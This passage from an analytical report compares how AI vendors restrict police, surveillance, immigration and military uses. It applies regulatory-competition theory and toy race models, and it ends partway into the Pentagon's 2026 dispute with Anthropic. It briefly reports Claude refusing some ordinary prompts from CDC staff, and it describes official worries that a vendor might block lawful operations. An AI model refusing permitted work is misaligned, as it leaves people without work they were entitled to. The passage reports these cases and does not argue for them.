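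### Police as customers

Anthropic's 2023 policy prohibited "any law enforcement application", but let US agencies use Claude for office work such as summarising documents, and for data analysis to find missing persons "and other applications" that did not impair people's liberty or rights. In June 2024 Anthropic moved the rule from a list for businesses into the standards for all users. It also extended the exceptions to police outside the United States, but narrowed "other applications" to "other related applications". The earlier wording would more easily have covered a police force using Claude to look for patterns in burglary reports.

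In September 2025 Anthropic dropped its general ban on police use and kept a list of forbidden uses. It said that the exceptions had made the old text hard to follow and that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may be true of how Anthropic already applied the rule, but the default in the text changed. A police use that nobody had thought of was previously forbidden unless it fitted an exception, and is now allowed unless it fits a ban, such as the one on police applications that impair civil liberties. Translating a leaflet for crime victims, for instance, no longer has to count as office work to be allowed.

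OpenAI went the other way on this point in November 2026, when it extended its approval requirement to law enforcement. *We're updating our Usage Policies* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the change as incorporating the company's existing national security principles. Under the policy, customers may "never" use the services for the listed biometric purposes, but a later section lets OpenAI grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" without specifying which, so it is unclear how far exceptions for approved police forces can go. The principles of July 2026 rule out mass domestic surveillance for every customer.

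### Tracking individuals, and the requests that Anthropic declined

All four vendors have restricted the tracking of individuals, but they differ on whose permission makes it acceptable. Google removed the language on surveillance from its AI Principles in 2025, but its rules for users of its generative models still required consent. Microsoft's code also required consent for ongoing surveillance of a person. OpenAI's rule in 2024 and most of 2025 forbade "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which left open whether a court could authorise it. The October 2025 revision forbade monitoring people's private information "without their authorization", so on a literal reading a warrant is not enough.

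Anthropic also relied on the target's consent, and by 2025 this was affecting federal contractors. In September 2025, two senior US officials told Semafor anonymously that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Semafor article, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025), reported that Anthropic would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and complained that it had not defined "domestic surveillance".

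The evidence comes from one side of the dispute, and Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a person familiar with the matter, whose account is consistent with that evidence. This person said that agencies used Claude for national security work such as cybersecurity, while the policy restricted domestic surveillance. The refusals are also consistent with the published policy. People under covert investigation do not consent to it, so a rule based on their consent prohibits nearly all covert police surveillance, even when a judge has approved it.

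Supporters of the rule can argue that US law allows much surveillance without a warrant, so legality is a weak test. The officials objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how agencies do their work. Albergotti sharpened the objection by comparing Claude with Microsoft Office, since nobody checks whether an agency uses Excel to count pencils or weapons. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a spreadsheet can't read intercepted messages and pick out people to watch, which is the ability both the agencies and the critics care about.

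The refusals caused the contractors trouble because they could not easily switch vendors. In some cases, Claude models were the only leading ones cleared for top secret work. A vendor with no close substitute can keep a strict rule more easily than one with several, and Albergotti thought the quality of Anthropic's models protected it for the time being.

Anthropic later tightened the clause. In 2025 it covered a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication". The November 2026 text adds biometrics, online activities and associations, and includes the analysis of data already collected. This matters for police and intelligence agencies with large archives, because an analyst could otherwise have argued that searching old records is not tracking. The new text also forbids users to improve surveillance tools meant for the prohibited purposes. But Anthropic has loosened two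 neighbouring rules since 2024. It now permits emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and scoring people for trustworthiness if they know about it or agree to it.

### Immigration enforcement

Immigration involves both police work and ordinary administration, and vendors' published rules treat it mainly as administration. OpenAI used to list migration and asylum among banned government decisions, but now requires human review of high-stakes actions. Google revised its policy in December 2024 to permit automated decisions in sensitive fields under human supervision, and its examples of such fields included neither migration nor policing. Google told TechCrunch that it had always allowed such decisions with supervision and was only making the rule clearer.

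Anthropic's 2024 policy did not mention immigration decisions, although its rules on legal matters may have covered them. The current version lists "determining immigration, asylum, or citizenship status" as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the model's recommendation and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some favourable decisions, such as granting a public benefit, but not for granting asylum.

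Anthropic's ban on police decisions covers immigration enforcement. It forbids suggestions about arrest and detention in any law enforcement process, so an ICE agent may not ask Claude whom to detain, though an asylum officer may ask it to recommend an outcome and then review the recommendation. Using Claude to compile a deportation list from people's social media posts would also break the tracking clause. All these limits apply only to customers without a tailored contract, and a federal immigration agency could ask for one.

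### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Vendors rarely enforce such rules publicly against a government customer. The best-documented case concerns Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with many of the recordings held in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the archive had helped prepare air strikes.

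Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and announced in May that it found no evidence of a breach of its terms. After the Guardian report, and amid employee protests, it commissioned a second review from outside lawyers. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Smith cited a long-standing principle that Microsoft does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft continued to provide other services to the Israeli defence ministry, including cybersecurity.

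Journalists' reporting triggered the decision, not Microsoft's own monitoring. Smith stressed that the company had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. Respecting customers' privacy therefore limits Microsoft's ability to notice when a government customer breaks the rules. Still, the case shows that a published limit can matter, because it gave reporters a rule to hold the company to.

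The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft cut anything off, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. In October 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Israel's large 2021 government cloud contract with Google and Amazon barred the two companies from restricting how Israel used their services. Microsoft had bid for that contract and lost, and sources told the reporters that refusing some Israeli demands had hurt its bid. If they are right, a vendor lost business by keeping stricter terms, which is the pressure that a race to the bottom requires. But the sources are anonymous, and price or quality may have mattered more.

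### Did the rules loosen?

The table lists the main changes and uses "looser" and "tighter" as the table of military rules does.

| Company | Date | Old rule | New rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 2020 | Sold general-purpose facial recognition | No longer offers it; supports existing clients | Tighter |
| Amazon | June 2020 | Police could use Rekognition | No police use for a year; extended indefinitely in May 2021 | Tighter |
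| Microsoft (facial recognition) | June 2020 | No pledge against sales to US police | No sales to US police until a national law exists | Tighter |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | May 2024 | No user may identify people by their faces | No facial recognition for US police; no live recognition on mobile cameras by any police | Looser for other users |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No high-risk government decision-making | No high-stakes automated decisions | Looser |
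| OpenAI | October 2025 | No biometric identification; no "unauthorized monitoring" | Bans on specific biometric uses; monitoring needs the person's authorisation | Both ways |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Approval for national security and intelligence uses | Approval for law enforcement too; published route to exceptions | Mostly tighter |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Businesses barred from police uses, with exceptions for US agencies | All users barred; exceptions open to any country's police but worded more narrowly | Both ways |
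| Anthropic | September 2025 | All police uses barred apart from listed exceptions | Only listed police uses barred | Looser text; Anthropic reports no change |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | No parole or sentencing decisions; narrower tracking clause | No suggested decisions at any stage; tracking clause covers stored data | Tighter |
| Google (rules for users) | December 2024 | No automated decisions in sensitive fields; no tracking without consent | Automated decisions allowed with supervision; tracking clause kept | Looser or clarified |

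AI vendors tightened some rules on surveillance and police use and loosened others, so competition did not steadily weaken every limit. OpenAI added an approval requirement for police in 2026, and Anthropic widened its tracking clause a year after that clause had angered the White House. The 2020 withdrawals also show that companies sometimes copy each other's restraint, at least when the public is watching and the sales at stake are small.

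The changes support a narrower claim, that vendors have become more willing to accept police forces as customers, as they have with armies, while their lists of what those customers may not do have grown longer. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with broad bans on police applications or decisions, and both now allow some police work. Whether this counts as a decline depends on how well the companies uphold the specific bans when a police force asks for a forbidden use. The published policies cannot show that, because both companies can grant private exceptions.

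## What theories of competition over standards predict

The dates of these policy changes cannot show which ones resulted from competition. Economists and lawyers have debated a similar problem since the 1950s, mostly as it applies to towns and states. Regulatory competition occurs when jurisdictions, or bodies that act like them, compete to attract business through the rules they offer. Scholars disagree about whether this makes rules worse, and the answer depends largely on who chooses between the rules and who bears the consequences.

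### Towns that compete for residents

Governments struggle to learn how much people want public services, because people can understate their wishes and hope that others will pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that local services largely escape this problem because people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and someone else picks one with a municipal golf course. Competition between towns then produces variety, and a town with high taxes and good schools can survive beside a town with low taxes and no good schools.

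The argument rests on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and do not depend on a local job. Services in one town neither help nor harm other towns. Each town has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, and tries to reach and keep that size.

Tiebout's assumption that a town's services don't affect its neighbours is the one that matters most for AI vendors. He knew that it often fails, since a town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. Where such effects are large, he thought some form of integration might be justified, and gave the state police and the FBI as examples.

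Fischel, in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, credits the economist Wallace Oates with the evidence that made the model influential. In a 1969 study of New Jersey suburbs, Oates found that homes cost more where schools spent more, and less where property taxes were higher, as expected if buyers compare towns. But Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, could prove a rigorous version of the theory only under assumptions that make local public goods essentially private. When Bewley relaxed them, towns sometimes reached no stable arrangement, or reached a wasteful one.

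### Delaware and the market for company law

In the United States, the state where a company is incorporated sets the law governing relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. States charge for incorporation, and Delaware has attracted most large public companies. Romano (2014), in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*, reports that these fees supplied an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000.

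William Cary and Ralph Winter started the modern debate about whether this market harms shareholders. Both assumed that companies can cheaply reincorporate in another state and that states want the fees. Cary argued in 1974 that managers choose the state, so states win companies by weakening managers' duties to shareholders, in what he called a "race for the bottom". Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the capital markets. A company under bad law pays more for capital and its share price falls. It may then fail or attract a hostile buyer, and its managers may lose their jobs, so managers will choose a state whose law makes the company more valuable.

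The two accounts predict opposite movements in share prices when a company announces that it will reincorporate elsewhere. Romano counts eight studies of such announcements, all of which found that prices rose more than the market would explain, by 1.28% on average. Companies often announce a new business plan at the same time, which could explain the rise, but an earlier study by Romano found no significant difference between moves with different kinds of plan. Comparisons of Delaware companies' accounts with those of other companies found almost no difference in performance, but these comparisons are harder to interpret because better companies may choose Delaware in the first place.

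Winter's mechanism is weakest when managers' own jobs are at stake. In the 1980s many states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, often because a local company feared a bid. Critics of state competition treat these laws as proof that the competition serves managers. Romano considers them an anomaly, noting that Delaware adopted such laws late and in a milder form. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually severe law, share prices fell, institutional investors protested and most of the state's public companies opted out.

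*Corporate Charter Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, disputes that the evidence favours Winter. It repeats Cary's view that companies choose the states that regulate them least, and says most scholars believe in a race to the top despite considerable evidence against it. Eldar and Magnolfi's *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (2025) fits Winter's account better. In their model, the growth of institutional ownership and of acquisitions explains Delaware's rising share of companies between 1980 and 2010, and institutional investors are the shareholders best able to demand protection.

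Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that Delaware's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over the important issues or threatens to, whereas both camps assume it comes from other states. If Roe is right, a credible threat of legislation can keep a standard in place even when the competitors themselves would lower it.

### Pollution rules and the case against a race

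American lawyers long justified federal pollution law with a race-to-the-bottom argument, in which each state weakens its rules to attract factories until all have dirtier air than they wanted. Richard Revesz challenged this in 1992 and again in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997). A state that relaxes its rules gains jobs, but its own residents breathe the dirtier air. If its officials weigh both, they stop relaxing the rules when another factory is worth less to residents than the clean air they would lose. Revesz drew on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which competing states arrive at the same standard they would have chosen together.

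Revesz added that a federal minimum for pollution would not end the competition, because states that want factories could cut taxes or relax workplace rules instead. The same objection applies to any single limit on AI use. If every vendor had to ban autonomous weapons, a vendor could still compete by relaxing its rules on surveillance.

The argument fails when the harm crosses a border. A state can set strict standards for its own air and still encourage factories to build tall chimneys near the state line, so that the smoke lands on its neighbour. Adler (2012) defends competition between states, but only where states cannot push the harms of their policies onto others. The argument also holds only if officials represent their residents. In the Oates and Schwab model, standards drop too low when a state relies on taxing capital, because the revenue from each new factory then makes dirtier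 air look worthwhile.

In *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, Swire (1996) also distinguishes looser rules from worse ones, and reads Revesz as allowing that a race towards laxity could have a desirable outcome.

David Konisky tested the race-to-the-bottom theory in 2007 with data on how American states enforced federal pollution law. States responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but the direction of their responses was mixed, whereas a race to the bottom would require them only to match cuts.

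### When strict rules spread

David Vogel, a political scientist, named the opposite of a race to the bottom the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later allowed other states to adopt California's limits. In 1990 it raised the national standard to roughly California's level. Carmakers needed California's buyers, and a company that had already paid to meet the strict standard had little reason to protect rivals that had not. Vogel found the same pattern in Europe, where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European limits.

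Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a "Brussels effect" in 2012 and in a 2020 book of that name. The European Union's rules spread abroad, Bradford argues, under five conditions:

- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- EU institutions have the expertise and the powers to enforce their rules.
- The EU chooses stricter rules than other places do.
- The rules attach to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, in contrast to capital.
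- Companies find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere than to run different versions for different places.

Bradford's evidence consists mainly of case studies, including data protection and chemicals. The fifth condition, that a company cannot easily divide its product by region, often decides the outcome. Facebook could divide its service. In 2018, shortly before the EU's new data protection law took effect, it moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one so that the law would not cover them.

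Statistical tests support the California effect, with a qualification. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) studied labour rights in 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, but the link was weaker for actual practice. AI vendors' written policies could likewise improve more than their practices.

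AI vendors partly meet Bradford's conditions. OpenAI's October 2025 rules on facial recognition resemble the EU's AI Act and apply to customers everywhere, as the Brussels effect predicts for a published policy that costs little to apply to everyone. But vendors make exceptions for selected governments, so their rules are easy to divide where governments want looser terms. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it sets no strict military rule for vendors to apply worldwide.

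### Where the comparison with vendors fails

An acceptable-use policy mostly protects people who are not the vendor's customers. In Tiebout's theory, the people who choose a town also live with its services. In Winter's argument, shareholders who suffer from bad company law can sell their shares, and Romano defends state competition partly because company law has no significant effects on outsiders. But when a police force buys a model to track people, the people it tracks cannot switch to a stricter vendor, and they may never learn which vendor the police used. A limit on surveillance therefore resembles a rule about smoke that drifts across state lines, the case in which Revesz and Adler would not trust competition.

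Some market pressure reaches vendors indirectly. Their staff may resign, other customers may leave and journalists may investigate, as happened when Microsoft cut off services to Unit 8200. These pressures depend on outsiders learning what the customer did, and armies and intelligence agencies often work in secret.

Voters can remove a government that lowers their protection, and a court can strike down its laws, but nobody elects a vendor. A vendor's limits bind only people who use its models, so one strict vendor protects people less than one strict state does. But a vendor that drops a limit does not legalise anything, and a legislature can still impose that limit on all vendors.

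Customers also differ from companies choosing a state of incorporation, because a company has only one such state at a time, while a ministry can buy from several vendors and send each task to whichever accepts it. That makes a strict rule easier to avoid. But Cary and Winter both assumed that companies can move easily, and the contractors who depended on Anthropic's cleared models in 2025 could not easily switch vendors.

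### A contract worth 200

An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A ministry has a contract worth 200 and wants vendors to drop a limit, such as a ban on tracking people without their consent. The vendors that drop the limit split the contract equally. If none does, all the vendors split it equally. A vendor that drops the limit also loses an amount *c*, which represents the harm to its reputation, staff and conscience.

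With two vendors, A and B, and *c* = 40, the payoffs are as follows.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 0, B gets 160 |
| A drops the limit | A gets 160, B gets 0 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 100 (half the contract) by keeping it too and 160 (200 − 40) by dropping it. If B drops the limit, A gets nothing by keeping it and 60 (100 − 40) by dropping it. Either way, A gains 60 by dropping the limit, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 60 each, although they would have got 100 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a race to the bottom in the full sense.

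With two vendors, dropping the limit is profitable only if *c*, the cost to a vendor of dropping it, is below 100. A vendor that would lose many of its staff might face a cost above 100 and keep the limit without any agreement.

With four vendors and *c* = 80, the race stops half-way.

| Vendors that drop the limit | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| One | 200 − 80 = 120 | 0 |
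| Two | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 |
| Three | 66.7 − 80 = −13.3 | 0 |
| Four | 50 − 80 = −30 | 0 |

When all four vendors keep the limit, each gets 50, but one of them can get 120 by dropping it. A second vendor would then get 20 by dropping the limit and nothing by keeping it, so it does the same. A third would lose 13.3 by dropping the limit, so it keeps it. Neither of the two that dropped the limit gains by restoring it, so two vendors with the limit and two without is a stable outcome. All four are worse off than when they all kept it.

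The calculation doesn't determine which two vendors loosen their policies. If costs differed, the vendors with the least to lose would probably go first. A mixture of strict and loose policies, like the one Davidson and colleagues found in 2025, is therefore compatible with a race, but it would also arise if vendors simply had different values. For the people the ministry wants to track, a race that only some vendors join may be as bad as one they all join, because the ministry needs only one willing vendor with a good enough model.

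More rivals also make a limit harder to keep. At *c* = 120, a vendor that dropped the limit would get 80. Two vendors would both keep it, because each gets 100 when they do. With four vendors, each gets only 50 when all keep it, so one of them would drop it.

#### Repeated contracts

Vendors usually compete for more than one contract, so they can punish each other. Suppose the two vendors with *c* = 40 face the same choice repeatedly, and each keeps the limit until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. Suppose too that a vendor bears the cost of 40 in every round it goes without the limit. Let *w* be the weight a vendor gives to the next contract compared with this one, so that if *w* = 0.6, 100 in the next round is worth 60 now.

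A vendor that always keeps the limit gets 100 + 100*w* + 100*w*² and so on, which adds up to 100/(1 − *w*). One that drops the limit gets 160 now and 60 in every later round, or 160 + 60*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that keeping the limit is at least as good when

100 ≥ 160(1 − *w*) + 60*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.6.

With four vendors and the same *c* = 40, a vendor gets 50 in each round while all keep the limit. A vendor that drops it alone gets 160 once. After that all four drop it, and each gets 50 − 40 = 10. The condition becomes

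50 ≥ 160(1 − *w*) + 10*w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ 110/150, or about 0.73.

How often contracts come up affects *w*. A vendor that discounts future income by 10% a year and expects a contract of this size every five years gives the next one a weight of about 0.62. That is just enough for two such vendors to keep the limit, but not for four. The weight would be lower for a vendor that is short of cash or expects one contract to settle the market.

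This result also depends on the assumption that the loss of 40 recurs every round. If the public forgets and a vendor loses the 40 only once, the threat of retaliation does not deter it from dropping its limit. After both vendors have dropped the limit, each gets 100 in every round, as before, so the vendor that moved first keeps its gain of 60. Lasting criticism would therefore do more to protect a limit than the threat that rivals will follow.

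#### Rivalry or the buyer

With the same numbers, a vendor without rivals would keep the limit, because it gets 200 with the limit and 160 without it. In this version, a single buyer can influence the vendor only because another vendor might grant the buyer's wish.

If a ministry refuses to buy from any vendor that keeps the limit, even a vendor without rivals would drop it, to get 160 instead of nothing. Two vendors would also both drop it, as before, but now they prefer that to both keeping it, since each gets 60 instead of nothing. This is not a race to the bottom, because they would have made the same choice together. If the buyer also penalises vendors for refusing, keeping the limit leaves them even worse off.

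The policies alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, because two vendors drop the same limit in both. The difference is what the buyer would have done if every vendor had refused to drop the limit. If the buyer would have bought anyway, an agreement between the vendors would preserve the limit. If the buyer would have bought from none of them, the vendors would not want such an agreement.

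### Models of AI races

Most formal work on competition between AI developers concerns the danger that a developer skips safety precautions to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work most often starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

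Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n* for *n* teams. Each team cuts its safety until the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

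With µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls to zero. When µ is large, capability decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

For acceptable-use policies, the closest equivalent of a low µ is a market where AI models are nearly interchangeable, so buyers can choose a vendor for its terms. A vendor with a clearly better model, as Albergotti thought Anthropic had in 2025, has less need to loosen its terms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer theoretical model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with the same result for the number of rivals, in which splitting an industry into more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

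Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can be higher when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival knows it has to cut corners.

The main objection to this model is that each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their development speed at every moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability can at full speed. When the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood grows with the gap. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the stable outcome is for the leader to pause until safety or its rival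 catches up. In between, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is easier when firms are patient and safety research moves quickly.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a much simpler game with the same three zones. If players can only always play safe or always play unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 52%, only safe play is stable above about 92%, and both are stable in between. The experiment links unsafe choices to falling behind, which suggests watching the vendors that are losing business as well as the market leader.

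Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. They argue that if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise suggests that secrecy makes restraint harder. When the risk is high relative to profits, firms in its model want to stop only if their rivals stop, and if they cannot watch each other well, each waits for the other to give up first.

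The second view of secrecy fits vendors' policies better, because a vendor's published rules are visible but its contracts and exceptions usually are not. In the two-vendor example, the vendor that kept the limit would know it had lost a contract but might blame price or quality. If it learned the real reason only after losing two contracts, the other vendor would collect 160 twice, and the weight needed to keep the limit would rise from 0.6 to about 0.77.

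The hopeful part of Fudenberg and Koh's result applies less well to use policies. Their firms hold back because a disaster would ruin both of them. When a police force arrests the wrong person because of a model's mistake, that person suffers most of the harm and the vendors keep making money. This resembles the low-risk zone, where racing is the only stable outcome. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took society's losses into account, and use limits exist mainly to prevent such losses.

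### What makes restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when companies can escape a race to the bottom on safety. They named five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate, and these translate directly into the two-vendor table.

- High trust: the vendor thinks it likely that its rival will keep the limit.
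- Shared upside: both do well when both keep it (the 100).
- Low exposure: a vendor that keeps it alone does not lose much (the 0).
- Low advantage: a vendor that drops it alone does not gain much (the 160).
- Shared downside: both do badly when both drop it (the 60).

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, although they too want to reach the market first, because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. They think these pressures are weaker on AI companies, partly because the harm from AI products often falls on third parties. One of their examples is a risk-scoring tool for courts, which is more likely to harm the accused than the court that buys it.

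Trust alone would not lead the two vendors in the example to keep the limit. If A believes with probability *p* that B will keep it, A expects 100*p* from keeping it and 160*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 100*p* + 60, from dropping it. A therefore expects 60 more from dropping it, however much it trusts B.

Trust matters once the first vendor to drop the limit takes most of the criticism. Suppose a vendor loses 110 from criticism if it drops the limit alone, but still only 40 if both drop it. A vendor that drops it alone now gets 90, less than the 100 it gets if both keep it. If *p* is the probability that B keeps the limit, A should keep it too when 100*p* is at least 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which means A must be at least 86% sure that B will keep it. Both vendors keeping the limit and both dropping it are now stable outcomes, and a rumour that B is about to drop it could be enough to make A do the same.

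Trust sometimes makes vendors less likely to cooperate, as Askell and colleagues concede in their footnotes. In the four-vendor example with *c* = 80, a vendor that expects the other three to keep the limit gains 70 by dropping it. It gains only 20 if it expects one of them to drop the limit, and it loses money if it expects two to do so. The more a vendor trusts its rivals, the more it is tempted to drop the limit. Public assurances that every vendor shares the same limits could therefore encourage one of them to abandon those limits.

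Askell and colleagues also point out that competition that hurts companies can benefit everyone else, as a price war does. Cooperation between vendors on a usage limit deserves support only if the limit protects people, and antitrust law may forbid such cooperation even then.

Their footnotes give another reason to doubt voluntary agreements. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other, more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. One likely reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose penalties. In the two-vendor example with *c* = 40, a penalty above 60 for dropping the limit would make both vendors keep it, however little they trusted each other. With four vendors and the same *c*, the penalty would have to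 exceed 110.

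## How one large buyer pushed for "any lawful use"

A buyer that dislikes a vendor's limits can buy from another vendor, but in early 2026 the Pentagon went further. It told Anthropic to drop two limits, then declared the company a security risk when Anthropic refused. Both sides filed evidence in court, which makes this the best-documented case of a customer pressing an AI vendor to loosen its terms.

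### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers was already looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

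In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause covering the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. The Pentagon had therefore already loosened Anthropic's terms before their public dispute, which concerned only the two remaining restrictions.

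On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every department contract for AI services. In an AI strategy memo, he told the department to put "any lawful use" into those contracts and asked for models free of usage constraints. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, kept exchanging draft wording with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until early March. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing military operations.

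A question about one operation damaged these talks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

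Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits, even though the supply-chain designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use.

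Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

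Hegseth then signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a summary of the California case, notes that in September Anthropic was still the only American company with such a designation.

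### The Pentagon's argument

Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," decide what the armed forces do. On this view, which also appears in OpenAI's national security principles, a supplier that forbids a lawful operation is making a decision that belongs to officials who answer to voters.

The Pentagon also worried that a commander would have to depend on a company's staff to answer the phone and agree to a use. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A model's training could also get in the way unintentionally. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial model, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.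 Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the Pentagon in court, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects to a vendor staying inside critical military systems while reserving control over lawful uses.

The department also denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and it objected to the principle that a vendor could set them. But a spokesman's statement is not binding, and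 "human involvement" can mean much less than a person approving each attack.

### Anthropic's argument

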